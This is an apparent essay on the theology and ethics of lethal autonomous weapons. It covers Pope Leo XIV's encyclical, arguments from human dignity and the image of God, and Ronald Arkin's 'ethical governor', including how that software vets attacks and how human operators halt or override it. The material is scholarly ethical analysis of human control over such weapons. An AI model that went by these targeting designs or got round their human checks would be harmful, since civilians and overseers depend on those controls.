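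The step is still plausible. Suppose a judge signs a death sentence without opening the file, and a careful judge would have passed the same sentence. The condemned man can still fairly complain that nobody considered him. An atheist could agree, but paragraph 50 adds a reason to think the complaint is very serious: God made this man for relationship, and the people who ended his life never dealt with him as a person.

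It is harder to say what recognizing a person adds when a camera has already correctly identified an armed enemy. The best answer draws on paragraph 102, which is about automated decisions on jobs, credit and public services. There Leo quotes Pope Francis's remark that such systems do not know compassion, mercy, forgiveness or "the hope that people are able to change". In paragraph 128 he adds that a person's future "is not calculable". These passages are not about war, but they could also apply to a man whom software has marked as a threat and who may be about to desert. They help to explain why Leo objects in paragraph 198 to turning defence into "threat prediction".

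A human analyst could miss that too, and better software might notice it. But a soldier who is entitled to fire can still choose not to. Engineers could program a weapon to spare one lawful target in ten, but nobody would call that mercy. On this account, recognizing someone as a person includes being able to spare him when no rule requires it. This argument goes beyond what Leo says about weapons, though it uses only ideas he supplies elsewhere.

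The contrast between a face and a function is a problem for the argument because "combatant" is a function. The laws of war let soldiers kill an enemy for his role, whatever his character. If recognizing a person means looking past his function, ordinary soldiers constantly fail to do it, and so do the crews of older weapons who never see the people they hit. A defender of the argument could instead require only that whoever makes the decision be able to recognize the target as a person, whether or not he does. This weaker standard still separates a soldier from a machine, but it gives the target only a chance of being recognized.

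### Is it an argument from dignity or from the image?

Robert Maginnis, a retired officer, reviewed the encyclical in The Washington Stand three days after its launch. He agreed with its rule on weapons but thought the foundation was incomplete. In his view, the encyclical bases its case on human dignity, while Christians can base it on the image of God, which a machine "cannot possess and cannot honor".

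Maginnis is right about the passage on weapons but wrong about the encyclical as a whole. He treats dignity and the image of God as alternatives, but for Leo dignity follows from the image. In paragraph 50 Leo calls creation in the image of God "the great biblical affirmation" at the heart of the Christian understanding of the person, and he uses it to explain dignity. When he mentions dignity again in paragraph 197, anyone who has read the earlier chapters knows that it rests on the image of God.

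Maginnis writes that machines have no capacity "to recognize the image of God in another human being". Leo's encyclical contains all the parts of that claim but never puts them together. "Cannot possess" and "cannot honor" also make two separate arguments, the first about the decider and the second about the victim. Maginnis would need to explain why a thing that cannot honour the image may not be used against someone who bears it, since a bullet cannot honour it either.

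Leo does not explain why he left the image of God out of the passage on weapons. The most likely reason is that his audience includes people who do not accept Genesis, among them the governments that papal diplomats try to persuade. He can also appeal to Catholic teaching that reason can discover universal values by examining human nature, as he does in paragraph 56. In the same paragraph, though, he warns that people have stopped looking for the foundation of human rights, and that those in power may one day deny rights that now seem untouchable. If so, stating the rule on weapons without its foundation has a drawback. Many soldiers and officials will read only paragraph 198, and Maginnis's complaint is fair when applied to that paragraph alone.

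The USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), a short guide from the US bishops' conference, quotes the sentence on recognition but explains it mainly in terms of moral agency. Its heading calls moral judgment in war "An Exclusively Human Domain". The bishops cite Psalm 115:16, in which God gives the earth "to the children of Adam", a verse that fits the functional reading better than it fits Leo's. They do not mention the image of God either. They add that autonomous weapons harm soldiers and leaders as well as targets, because the weapons make the actions of those soldiers and leaders "inherently less human".

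### The earlier Vatican note

The encyclical's emphasis on recognition is clearer in comparison with *Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025 under Pope Francis. The note's first paragraph says that Christians regard intelligence as "an essential aspect" of how God created humans in his image. That view is much closer to Aquinas and the substantive reading than to paragraph 50 of the encyclical.

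The note's objection to autonomous weapons fits this starting point. Independent Catholic News reports that the note calls weapons able to strike without direct human intervention a cause for "grave ethical concern". Francis used the same phrase in his 2024 World Day of Peace message, where he contrasted the human capacity for moral judgment with a collection of algorithms. The note repeats his reason, that the weapons lack this capacity. It also gives a more practical objection, that such weapons could take war "well beyond the scope" of human oversight (quoted in Church Times, 2025).

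The note rests more on moral judgment than the encyclical does and is closer to the theologians' court brief, though the difference is one of emphasis. Leo cites the note twice in paragraph 197, for its point about last resort and its call for strict constraints, and he keeps its concern with moral judgment in paragraph 198. But he widens moral judgment to include recognizing the other person. A machine's record of sound verdicts is therefore not enough to show that it can judge whether to kill, though it might seem enough if judgment meant only reaching sound verdicts.

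### Could a machine enter the relation?

An opponent can accept the relational reading but deny that it excludes machines permanently. Dorobantu warned in 2022 that human-level AI could unsettle this reading as much as the others. People already confide in chatbots and receive advice and comfort from them. If the image of God lies in relationship, the opponent sees no reason why a machine that came to have real relationships could not recognize a person.

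Leo answers in paragraphs 99 and 100 that AI systems imitate some functions of human intelligence but have no body, feel no joy or pain, do not grow through relationships and do not know "from within" what love or responsibility is. He says their words of friendship produce only the appearance of a relationship, even when people find them helpful. Near the end of the encyclical, he adds that no computational system, "however sophisticated", can create a conscience or a heart that gives itself.

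Paragraph 98 makes that confidence harder to justify. There Leo says that any statement about AI may soon be out of date, that developers "cultivate" these systems more than they build them, and that the systems' internal representations and processes are still unknown. If nobody knows what happens inside them, it is fair to ask how he knows that they understand nothing. Some of his denials still hold, since a language model plainly has no body and no court can hold it responsible. But his own caution seems to apply to the claim that it doesn't understand what it produces.

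The image of God and the ability to recognize a person are separate things, and a machine might lack either. In paragraph 50, the image is a gift that does not depend on ability, so a patient does not lose it by falling silent and a machine could not earn it by becoming good at conversation. Progress in AI therefore does not threaten the doctrine, but the list of missing abilities in paragraph 99 also cannot prove that machines lack the image. For that, Leo would have to make a claim about God's will, namely that God has not called machines into communion with him.

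Recognizing a person differs from bearing the image of God because it is something a person does, and an infant who bears the image cannot yet do it. The argument against letting machines decide to kill needs only the claim that machines cannot recognize persons. This claim is about ability, so building better machines could in principle show it to be false.

The most interesting defence is in paragraph 122, where Leo writes that we can recognize the dignity of others "precisely because we experience limits", such as vulnerability, suffering and failure. A soldier knows what he is taking from the man he kills because he could lose it himself, whereas a drone has no life to lose. This explains well how human beings come to recognize each other, but it does not show that only mortal beings can do so. Christians believe that God knew the worth of every person before he took on human weakness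 in Christ, and the angels Aquinas describes are also immortal.

Language models have made it conceivable for a drone to hover over a wounded fighter, ask him in his own language to surrender, and listen to his reply. Such a drone would meet several of the conditions for a real encounter that Herzfeld took from Barth, since it would speak, listen and perhaps summon a medic. Leo would call this the appearance of a relationship. The fighter would have more hope than under a silent drone, but the two sides would still disagree about whether anyone had met him, and neither could settle that by watching the drone.

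Even if the opponent won this dispute, armies would gain little. A machine that could truly recognize a person would have a strong claim to be a person itself, and the army could no longer own it, copy it and expend it on a target like equipment. The case for autonomous weapons depends on their being tools that can take risks in place of soldiers, and a machine that satisfied paragraph 198 would probably no longer be a tool. The objection therefore weakens the word "never" in the relational argument much more than it weakens a rule governing the weapons that armies now want.

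### Eighteen centuries of slavery

A critic might instead attack the doctrine's record, and Leo himself provides the evidence. In paragraph 176 he says the Church continuously affirmed the dignity of every human being, created in God's image, but took eighteen centuries to recognize explicitly that this dignity was fully incompatible with slavery. Church institutions owned slaves in antiquity and the Middle Ages. In the fifteenth century, popes responded to rulers' requests by legitimizing the subjugation, and sometimes the enslavement, of "infidels".

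In his notes, Leo XIV cites four papal bulls issued between 1435 and 1455. He also cites an 1866 reply to a missionary bishop in East Africa, in which the Holy Office, the Vatican's doctrinal authority, still distinguished moral from immoral aspects of slavery. He dates the formal and universal condemnation of slavery to Leo XIII, whose letter on the subject appeared in 1888. Leo XIV asks for pardon in the name of the Church.

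The objection is that a doctrine which coexisted with slavery for so long settles few practical questions. Popes affirmed that people are made in God's image and still authorized enslavement, so a general could affirm the same doctrine and still release a swarm of drones.

Leo's explanation is that the Church grew in its understanding of a truth it already held, and that political and economic needs "overcame the demands of the Gospel". This is only partly satisfying, because the bulls and the reply of 1866 were official acts. The Church's own authorities did not see what the teaching required, so the failure went beyond believers who ignored clear teaching.

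The history therefore shows that no rule follows from the image of God alone. To conclude from the image that slavery should be abolished, people also had to accept that owning a human being is incompatible with that person's dignity. Many Christians believed in the image for centuries without accepting this. The argument about weapons has a similar gap between paragraphs 50 and 198, where the reader has to supply a step. Someone can sincerely believe that enemy soldiers bear God's image and still deny that their killer owes them recognition, so an appeal to Genesis alone does not answer him.

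The doctrine still seems to have some use. In each error that Leo lists, authorities under pressure from powerful states found reasons why the image did not protect a particular group of people. That is a reason to be suspicious when a defence ministry explains why a weapon it wants is compatible with human dignity. In paragraph 177 Leo asks his readers to treat the memory of slavery as "a call to vigilance", so that the Church does not have to ask for pardon again. He applies this to human trafficking, and extending it to weapons is an inference. Vigilance is also an incomplete guide, since people who expect autonomous weapons to save lives will say that refusing them could be the next mistake.

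Slavery raises a more awkward problem for the argument from recognition. The slave traders and the officials who licensed them had consciences, bodies and mortality, everything that Leo says a machine lacks, yet they looked people in the face and sold them. Human control over weapons therefore guarantees only that someone capable of recognition is present. Armies that took paragraph 198 seriously would have to ask what helps soldiers to see an enemy as a person and what stops them. Of the three criteria in paragraph 199, only the one about time for moral judgment begins to address this.

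### Is just war theory "outdated"?

The Catholic scholars' brief relies on the rules of just war. Two months after they filed it, the pope wrote in paragraph 192 of *Magnifica Humanitas* that just war theory "is now outdated", and opponents could easily quote this against the brief.

The full sentence is narrower. Leo keeps "the right to self-defense in the strictest sense" and objects that people have too often used the theory "to justify any kind of war". He presents this as a reaffirmation, citing a passage in Francis's encyclical *Fratelli Tutti* that says governments have claimed a justification for every recent war. That passage also warns against reading the Catechism's strict conditions for legitimate defence too broadly, but does not withdraw them.

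Just war theory has two parts, one about when a state may go to war and another about how it may fight. Leo's complaint is about the first, and he still uses much of the second under other names. Under his third criterion in paragraph 199, armies must not confuse combatants with noncombatants or ignore the effect on defenceless populations. In paragraph 203 he laments that people now regard proportionality and respect for civilian lives as "naïve relics of the past".

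The brief's main argument depends only on the rules for how wars are fought, so a Catholic can accept it while doubting that any modern war of choice is just. Paragraph 192 therefore doesn't undermine the reasoning. It does weaken the brief's presentation, because the scholars called this argument authoritative, and the theory it comes from has lost some of its authority. They could restate the argument in terms of the laws of armed conflict or Leo's own criteria without changing much.

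Maginnis objects from the other side, writing in The Washington Stand that the rules on civilians and proportionality "grow more urgent, not less" as algorithms threaten to replace human judgment. He argues that giving up the theory would remove the last principled vocabulary for evaluating AI in war. He reads Leo as saying that autonomous weapons have made the theory obsolete, but Leo gives a different reason in paragraph 192. The theory is also not the last principled vocabulary, since paragraphs 198 to 200 contain another. But Maginnis is right that Leo depends on the tradition Leo criticizes, because the criterion about civilians would have no content without some rule of discrimination.

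The American bishops' (USCCB) guide does not address the difficulty. It leaves out the word "outdated" but quotes the sentence immediately after it, which describes dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness as better tools than war.

The argument from recognition also needs part of what Leo seems to discard. If no killing in war were permissible, killing by machine would be wrong only in the way that all other killing in war was, and no special rule about algorithms would be needed. Leo comes close to this view when he writes that AI cannot remove "the intrinsic inhumanity of conflict". But by keeping self-defence, he accepts that a soldier may sometimes kill an invader who bears the image of God. The victim argument then has to show what that invader loses if a machine kills him instead.

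## Landmines and artillery: whether death by machine wrongs the victim more

Suppose an invading soldier is sheltering in a trench. A gun crew fifteen kilometres away, who know only a map reference, could kill him with a shell. He could step on a mine that an engineer buried months earlier. Or an autonomous drone could pick him out with its camera and dive at him. He could die in any of these ways without anyone having looked at him. If killing him with the drone insults the image of God in him, a defender of the victim argument has to explain why killing him with the shell or the mine does not, or accept that it does.

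### Heyns's secular version

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, made the best-known form of the argument without appealing to God. As special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, he sent a report on "lethal autonomous robotics" to the UN Human Rights Council in April 2013 and asked states to suspend their development. States discussed the report on 30 May, and Heyns warned them of "mechanical slaughter". This was the first time states had discussed fully autonomous weapons in an international forum, according to *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* by the campaign group Article 36.

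Heyns asked whether it was "inherently wrong" to let machines decide whom to kill, enemy fighters included, even if they obeyed the laws of war and saved lives on average. If it was, he thought, nothing else could justify using them. He believed that a human being somewhere should make the decision and take responsibility for each life lost, and that machines should not have this power because they "lack morality and mortality". He also reported the complaint that such weapons treat people like "vermin".

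Most of this concerns whoever decides to kill. The complaint that people are treated like vermin concerns the victim, and Heyns later expanded it. Sharkey (2018), in a survey of the debate called *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, reports Heyns's view that the target becomes "an object that has to be destroyed" and cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity. However, a person under shellfire cannot make that appeal either.

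The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018) quotes Heyns calling unmanned force an "affront to human dignity", but he was writing about law enforcement. The phrase is easier to defend in that setting because police do not use artillery against suspects, so nobody can object that police already kill people they have never seen.

Heyns did consider one comparison with older weapons, made by writers who argued that if robots are objectionable because they make war too easy for their owners, then so are drones and high-altitude bombing. He replied that reducing the danger to one side's soldiers differs in kind from removing it altogether. That may be right, but the distinction concerns the attackers' safety, and a soldier under shellfire is no better off if the gun crew are also in danger.

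### Kahn's three obstacles

In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, the philosopher Leonard Kahn (2022) uses "Prohibitionism" for the view that these weapons violate human dignity and that states should therefore ban them. He sees three obstacles to it. People disagree about what dignity is, and the concept is hard to turn into a workable rule. An absolute ban seems implausible if the weapons could sometimes serve a good cause. And Prohibitionists need a property, which he calls P, that all autonomous weapons and no others have and that is always incompatible with dignity, but they have not agreed on one.

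Kahn does not discuss shells or mines, but they are an obvious test for any candidate for P. The table applies some candidates to the man in the trench.

| Feature of his death | Shell | Mine | Autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person who used the weapon never saw him | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| He had nobody to plead with | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody knew which individual the weapon would kill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
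| Nobody judged the target near the time of the attack | No | Yes | Depends how long it searches |
| A device sorted him from other people | No | No | Yes |

Only the last feature distinguishes the drone from both landmines and artillery, so a Prohibitionist who relies on it still has to show that such sorting always violates dignity.

Kahn himself still appeals to dignity, which he treats as a status that people have because of valuable features found in most mature human beings, especially the capacity to govern their own lives. In a just war, an attack meets his basic standard of respect if it is militarily necessary and the attackers distinguish combatants from noncombatants, do not target the latter, and minimize incidental harm to them. A machine meets the standard if it does what a responsible soldier would do. A shell aimed at the trench could pass, and so could the drone. A mine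 that lies in a field after the war fails, because it cannot tell a soldier from a farmer. The standard gives much less guidance on what anyone owes the soldier.

Kahn supports his view with an invented war in which an officer on the just side must capture a position. The only soldiers available would probably attack civilians, but the officer also has autonomous weapons that can identify civilians very accurately. Kahn thinks the officer may use the weapons, and must use them if capturing the position would also prevent large-scale assaults on civilians. He reaches the same answer when a well-behaved company is available, provided the machines are even more accurate and nothing else counts against them. He concedes that in July 2022 real machines could do this in few if any settings.

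Kahn then considers the objection that autonomous weapons treat people like vermin. If a university buys a derelict building full of disease-carrying pests, few people would object to sending in a robot to kill them. Many would object to sending it against people, even if it never hit the wrong one, because that would express contempt. Kahn accepts for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons express contempt for enemy soldiers, but he regards this as a violation of "non-basic" dignity. Violations of basic dignity, such as torture, rape and enslavement, damage a person's fundamental ability to direct his own life. Contempt alone does not do this, but failing to protect civilians most likely does, so Kahn concludes that the officer should use the machines even if they express contempt for the enemy.

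Kahn concludes that respect for dignity may forbid, permit or even require these weapons, depending largely on the technology. He calls this view "Weak Restrictionism". It therefore gives states a reason to continue research, which Prohibitionists would have to stop.

A theologian has grounds to reject Kahn's measure of the insult. Mutilating a dead soldier does not affect his ability to direct his life, yet it is a war crime, and Robert Sparrow (2016) argues in *Robots and Respect* that it is wrong because of the disrespect it expresses. If nothing can diminish ontological dignity, as Pope Leo teaches, then lost abilities cannot be the measure of an offence against it. But this is not enough to defend an absolute ban, because anyone forced to choose between dishonouring a corpse and letting a child die should save the child. Kahn's cases give good reason to think that other duties can outweigh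 the insult, though not that the insult is minor.

### Is the wrong peculiar to autonomous weapons?

The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whose 2016 essay Sharkey summarizes, wants to reserve "dignity" for a short list of individual rights, including the right not to suffer severe humiliation and the right not to serve merely as a means to other people's ends. He objects to "inflationary" uses that make the word a synonym for morality or an expression of disgust. He thinks soldiers have a weak claim that autonomous weapons violate their dignity, because they know what war involves and may be able to opt out. Civilians have a stronger claim, since living under unpredictable and inscrutable machines could cause dread as severe as torture. But missiles and remotely piloted drones can cause such dread too.

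Birnbacher dismisses the soldiers too quickly. Conscripts usually cannot opt out, and a volunteer who accepts that the enemy may shoot him has not agreed to every other means of killing him. Poison gas, for example, wronged soldiers in 1917 even though they knew about it.

Sharkey, who supports a ban on autonomous weapons, asks whether they offend dignity in a way that other weapons do not. One could argue that all war offends dignity, or that every weapon causing extreme suffering does, but neither argument distinguishes autonomous weapons from others. One could also argue that they differ because they cannot understand the value of the lives they take. Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons do offend dignity but "are not unique in this respect". She would rather base the case for a ban on their inability to tell civilians from fighters.

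The objection that a drone does not understand the value of life needs an extra premise. A shell does not understand it either, but nobody objects to shells on that ground, because nobody gives them a task that requires understanding. The drone's lack of understanding matters only if it has taken over such a task, and saying that it has is the decider argument.

Sharkey also discusses a suggestion by the writer Pop that dignity may be a high rank that once belonged to nobles and now belongs to everyone, so that being killed by a lesser thing is an affront. This fits the functional reading of the image well, since Middleton reads Genesis as giving every man and woman a royal title. Pop observes that opponents of autonomous weapons do not argue this way. They may be wise not to, because a shell ranks no higher than a drone, and death by artillery would therefore be the same affront. The idea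 also has an ugly precedent in Judges 9, where a woman drops a millstone on Abimelech's head and he orders his armour-bearer to finish him off so that nobody can say a woman killed him.

### Autonomy as a continuum

Eason (2021), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a master's thesis at Duke University, questions whether autonomous weapons are a distinct class. He places them on a continuum that begins with the crossbow, whose bolt can be blown off course by the wind. Machine-gun bullets may land ten feet from the aiming point at 800 yards. Aegis, an American naval defence system with four modes, is much further along the continuum. In one mode a sailor directs every attack, while in another the system fires at any threat that meets criteria set before the voyage, unless a sailor stops it. Eason argues that critics must say where on this continuum autonomy becomes wrong.

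The crossbow is a poor starting example because a bolt that wind pushes into the wrong man hits him by chance, not by selection. Aegis is a better example. The same ship, with the same missiles, crosses any plausible line when a sailor changes the mode, so a rule would have to cover how people use a weapon as well as how engineers build it. That makes the line harder to police, but the two ends of the continuum still differ. Heyns also called autonomy a continuum, yet he objected to its far end.

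*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) proposes definitions that specify a weapon's level of autonomy, the functions it performs by itself, and whether it targets people or objects. These definitions would put Aegis, which shoots at missiles and aircraft, in a different class from a drone that hunts soldiers. The paper acknowledges that a weapon aimed at objects can also be lethal, since some vehicles have crews, but holds that targeting vehicles simplifies the moral questions. It complicates them for the victim argument, because a tank crew bear the image of God as much as a soldier in a trench does, and a weapon that recognizes only the tank does not detect the crew.

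### The gunner's judgment

A defender of the victim argument can answer that the gunner, unlike the drone, judges a particular target at a particular moment. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins develop this answer into a theory of what soldiers owe one another in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020). They argue that soldiers on each side give up their right not to be attacked, but only to opponents who can bear duties in return. Such an opponent must understand the value of a human life, and they think this requires having a life of one's own to lose.

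A missile officer on a submarine qualifies for the permission to kill. He cannot see the people he will kill, but he chooses the target and can feel how serious the choice is. A machine cannot receive this permission, and the officer cannot pass it on, just as an accountant who has a client's permission to see her papers may not send them to another firm. If he launches an autonomous weapon, the soldiers it hits can therefore resent him in a way that soldiers hit by his missile cannot.

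This gives the victim a complaint of his own, but it rests on a premise about who may decide to kill. Skerker and colleagues also concede that an unsophisticated autonomous weapon is only a tool, so the person who launches it does the killing. Strangely, a crude drone that matches shapes would then not wrong the soldier in this way, but a sophisticated one would, even if it followed the laws of war as well as any human and the soldier might reasonably prefer to face it.

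Sparrow explains why the contrast with the gunner is weaker if we treat the weapon as a tool. An officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away probably does not know whom he will kill, and a soldier who lays a mine cannot know, because it is not yet settled who will step on it. If these soldiers can still respect their enemies as persons, Sparrow sees no clear reason why a commander who releases a drone could not.

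The argument from the gunner's judgment is therefore a stronger objection to weapons that search for a long time than to machines as such. A commander who sends a drone over one trench for ten minutes has judged the place and time of the attack about as specifically as the gunner does. Letting it patrol a valley for a week is closer to laying a minefield. This supports limits on how long and how widely a weapon may search, but those limits would allow some autonomous attacks on people.

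### Does sorting people insult them?

A landmine explodes under anyone who steps on it, while an autonomous drone attacks a man because he matches a target profile. Soldiers must also sort people in order to spare civilians, so it is hard to argue that sorting alone makes death by drone the greater wrong. Suppose engineers fitted a mine with a sensor that stopped it from exploding under a child. If sorting is an insult, the new mine would be safer for children but more insulting to soldiers. Both could be true, but few soldiers would prefer the old mine.

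Sparrow borrows the philosopher Thomas Nagel's principle that whatever one does to another person must be aimed at him "as a subject". Skerker and colleagues think Nagel's main concern was that attackers should target people for something they chose to do, such as becoming combatants, and not for where they happen to be. By that test, using a drone that attacks only armed soldiers shows more respect than laying a mine.

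Sparrow's own case rests on what sending a robot to kill someone expresses. Respect depends partly on convention, as the treatment of corpses does, and he takes public hostility to these weapons as evidence that most people think using them shows contempt. Eason cites a survey for the campaign against them in which 62 per cent of respondents opposed their use and 21 per cent supported it. But people may oppose a weapon because they doubt it works.

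Sparrow admits that relying on convention makes his case weaker than critics of autonomous weapons might like. A theologian could add that God determines what people owe one another and custom determines only how they show it, as when burial customs express respect for the dead. Even so, if people grew as used to drones as they are to shells, sending a drone might no longer express contempt.

### If the older weapons are wrong too

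Someone who accepts the comparison between shells and drones can condemn both. The Anglican essayist cadoyle comes close to doing so. A soldier who charged with a bayonet had to face the man he killed, and cadoyle traces the loss of that contact to the American Civil War, pointing to the rifled musket, which extended the infantry's range from about 50 yards to 300 or more.

cadoyle's theological argument draws on Charles Raven, who argued in 1943 that specialists were solving the technical problems of war apart from moral reflection. Autonomous weapons would complete this process, because everyone involved would perform a technical task and nobody would think they had killed anyone. cadoyle writes that treating a human being as a target coordinate is "an act of desecration", because every human face is in some sense the face of God.

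Gunners aimed at coordinates long before computers, so this charge covers much of modern artillery. But cadoyle also grants that many artillerymen felt the weight of what they did. On that evidence, distance makes the victim easier to ignore, but a gunner can still think about him. Archers had also killed from a distance for thousands of years before 1861. According to Eason, Pope Urban II banned the crossbow in 1096 as hateful to God, but in 1239 another pope used mounted crossbowmen against fellow Christians.

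Bernhard Koch, a Catholic moral theologian in Hamburg, warns in Ethik und Militär's *Human Dignity and “Autonomous” Robotics* that anyone who objects to reducing people to data points will hear that other weapons do the same. To be consistent, the objector would have to condemn those weapons too, and armies that have used them successfully are unlikely to agree. The objection could still be correct, but it is a poor basis for a treaty on autonomous weapons alone.

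States have banned one older weapon that kills without anyone choosing the victim. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty covers mines that explode when a person steps on them or comes near, but not charges that a soldier sets off by hand. Heyns wrote that the machine's lack of morality and mortality was among the reasons for the ban, but elsewhere in the same report he traced the treaty to the rule against weapons with indiscriminate effects. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), likewise say the principle of distinguishing civilians from combatants helped the campaign succeed. The treaty shows that states can give up a weapon they already own, but it is weak evidence that they considered death by mine an insult to the victim.

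The arguments from dignity and from civilian protection each have a real weakness. Rosert and Sauer want campaigners against autonomous weapons to put dignity first, because an argument about protecting civilians would no longer hold once machines could identify them. Sharkey would put civilian protection first because the meaning of dignity is so unclear.

### What the man in the trench can complain of

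Koch suggests a narrower objection that still holds after the comparison. He thinks a person who kills should at least be aware of killing a human being. The gunner meets this standard, and so does the commander who launches a drone, unless the drone itself is the killer, as Koch believes it is. But Koch also says it is wrong to choose a technology that "precisely circumvents" recognition of the victim, and people can make that choice whether or not the drone counts as the killer.

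The gun crew could not see the man in the trench, but a drone operator with a working link could notice on camera that he had thrown down his rifle, and call off the attack. If the army removes the operator to save time or money, the man can complain that someone could have considered him and the army made sure nobody would. Heyns makes a similar point when he objects that delegation rules out "a moment of deliberation in those cases where it may be feasible". The image of God makes the complaint more serious, because the army has decided that someone who bears it is not worth a moment's attention.

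The complaint does not apply when the enemy has jammed the link, because nobody can look. The drone is then no worse than a shell in this respect. It may be better, since engineers could program it to hold its fire until someone shoots at it, while nobody can call back a shell if a man surrenders. The complaint also applies beyond autonomous weapons, to a pilot who ignores his video feed or an officer who approves a target's name in twenty seconds.

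Koch calls his own argument shaky and advises campaigners to give more weight to the security risks. He also says that people who hand over decisions about killing may be acting without dignity themselves, which shifts the concern from the person killed to those who kill. A theologian needs the decider argument's premise, that only a bearer of God's image may choose a man's death, to argue that being killed by the drone wrongs the man in the trench even when nobody could have looked at him. Without that premise, the victim argument supports a duty to look at the victim when possible, and the soldier who steps on a mine has at least as much reason to complain.

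## The "ethical governor": whether a weapon that killed fewer people should be allowed

The soldier in the trench bears God's image, but so does any family living in the farmhouse behind him. If a machine were less likely than a gun crew to kill that family by mistake, banning such machines would lead to more civilian deaths. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made this argument since the late 2000s without appealing to religion. He thinks robots may one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, and he designed software called the "ethical governor" to show how.

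### How the governor works

Arkin took the name from the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits. His version sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), researchers generally credit Arkin's group with the first working program that reasons explicitly about ethics.

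The programmers write each rule as a logical statement. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may fire. Obligations to attack come from the rules of engagement for the particular mission. When the control software proposes an attack, the process runs as follows:

1. The system confirms that people have authorized lethal force, that there is a military need for it, and that somebody has accepted responsibility.
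2. It compares the sensors' certainty that the target is a combatant with a minimum that people set before the mission. If the certainty is too low, the weapon may not attack, but it can move to get a better view.
3. It tests every active prohibition and blocks the attack if even one applies.
4. It looks for an obligation to attack. If there is none, the weapon holds its fire.
5. It takes the most effective weapon on board and searches for the release point that would do the least harm to civilians and buildings. If the harm is still too great for a target of that importance, it tries a less effective weapon.
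6. If some combination passes, the weapon fires. If none does, the governor suppresses the attack and reports the reason.

Arkin's team tested this on a simulated drone. In one scenario, enemy soldiers were at a funeral inside a zone where the drone was permitted to attack. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a taxi. The program found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare the hospital and the flats but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the attack.

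The program had worked as its designers intended. Its limit on civilian harm came from a table with five levels of military importance. A target at the lowest level justified no harm to civilians, one at the second level justified a little, and one at the top justified a lot. The designers called these values purely hypothetical, but an army that used such a governor would need real ones, and somebody would have to decide how many taxi passengers it could kill to destroy a convoy.

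That helps explain why *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey of such programs, concludes that no known ethical governor could make the inference needed to assess proportionality. Arkin's program does have a proportionality step, but it only estimates the harm and looks up the limit. The people who set the limit have already made the prudential judgment that the Catholic theologians demanded in their court brief, but they made it for all convoys of a given importance, not for this one. A newer AI model could weigh the details of a particular case, which a table cannot do. But the army would then lose one of the governor's main attractions, that anyone can read the rule that allowed or blocked an attack.

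The governor also depends on correct information about the target. If the camera labels a farmer with a hoe as a combatant at 95 per cent certainty, and the minimum required to fire is 90, the weapon can kill him even if every later step works perfectly. Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate identification was a major assumption of the project.

Human operators keep some control. They can stop an attack with something "like a big red button", as Arkin explained in *Ethical Robots* in Communications of the ACM. They can also force through an attack that the governor has blocked, but two people must approve the override, and military lawyers receive a record of it. An attack that passes every check needs no further approval, so a weapon with a governor is still autonomous.

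### Why Arkin expects fewer crimes

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin begins his argument with how soldiers behave. He relies on a 2006 survey of American soldiers and Marines in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated civilians by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone when it was not necessary. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

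Arkin argues that a robot could do better. It need not protect itself, so it can wait when it is unsure who someone is. It may have better sensors than human eyes and ears, and can combine information from more sources before firing. It feels no fear or anger. It need not share the human habit of fitting new information to existing expectations, which Arkin thinks helped lead the American cruiser *Vincennes* to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their crimes.

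Engelhardt and Kessler find theological support for this low opinion of soldiers. Luther and Calvin taught that sin had thoroughly corrupted human nature, leaving, in Calvin's view, only a small remnant of the image of God. Engelhardt and Kessler conclude that Arkin's pessimism is "undeniable" from a Protestant point of view. But the doctrine applies equally to the people who write the governor's rules and to the ministers who direct them. Arkin's own list of reasons why armies kill civilians includes genocide, collective punishment and the removal of future enemies. These are often policies, and a weapon that feels no hatred can still carry them out. Arkin's design requires two people's permission to change the permanent rules, but a government bent on massacre could easily find two people willing to give it.

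The lack of emotion may also remove a restraint. Andrew Walker, the Southern Baptist ethicist, argues in National Review that a machine carries no burden after taking a life, and so cannot be humane "in the way that matters". Arkin's evidence gives this some support. He cites a US Army study from the Second World War in which only 15 per cent of 400 men had fired at enemy positions, though 80 per cent had the chance. Historians have questioned those figures, but if they are even roughly right, many enemy soldiers lived because someone was reluctant to shoot them. Arkin treats this reluctance as a military failing, but for anyone who believes that the enemy also bears God's image, it is at least partly a virtue.

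In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin has a good answer to people who say that war is a human activity and should stay one. He replies that atrocities are a human activity too, so the slogan proves nothing. He thinks there might even be a "moral imperative" to use machines if they could reduce civilian deaths.

### What became of the idea

The US Army Research Office gave Arkin $300,000 over three years for the project, much less than his earlier defence grants. He told Communications of the ACM that researchers who hand in such work get "little or no feedback" and that he did not know whether the Defense Department would ever use it. In 2017 he and a colleague rebuilt the governor for health care to monitor how patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers treat each other.

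Arkin never presented the prototype as ready for war. In 2013 he called the work, which had been tested only in simulation, "baby-steps", and he supported Christof Heyns's call for a moratorium on such weapons. He opposed a permanent ban because he thought it would stop research before anyone knew whether the machines could protect civilians, but he would accept one if it turned out they could not.

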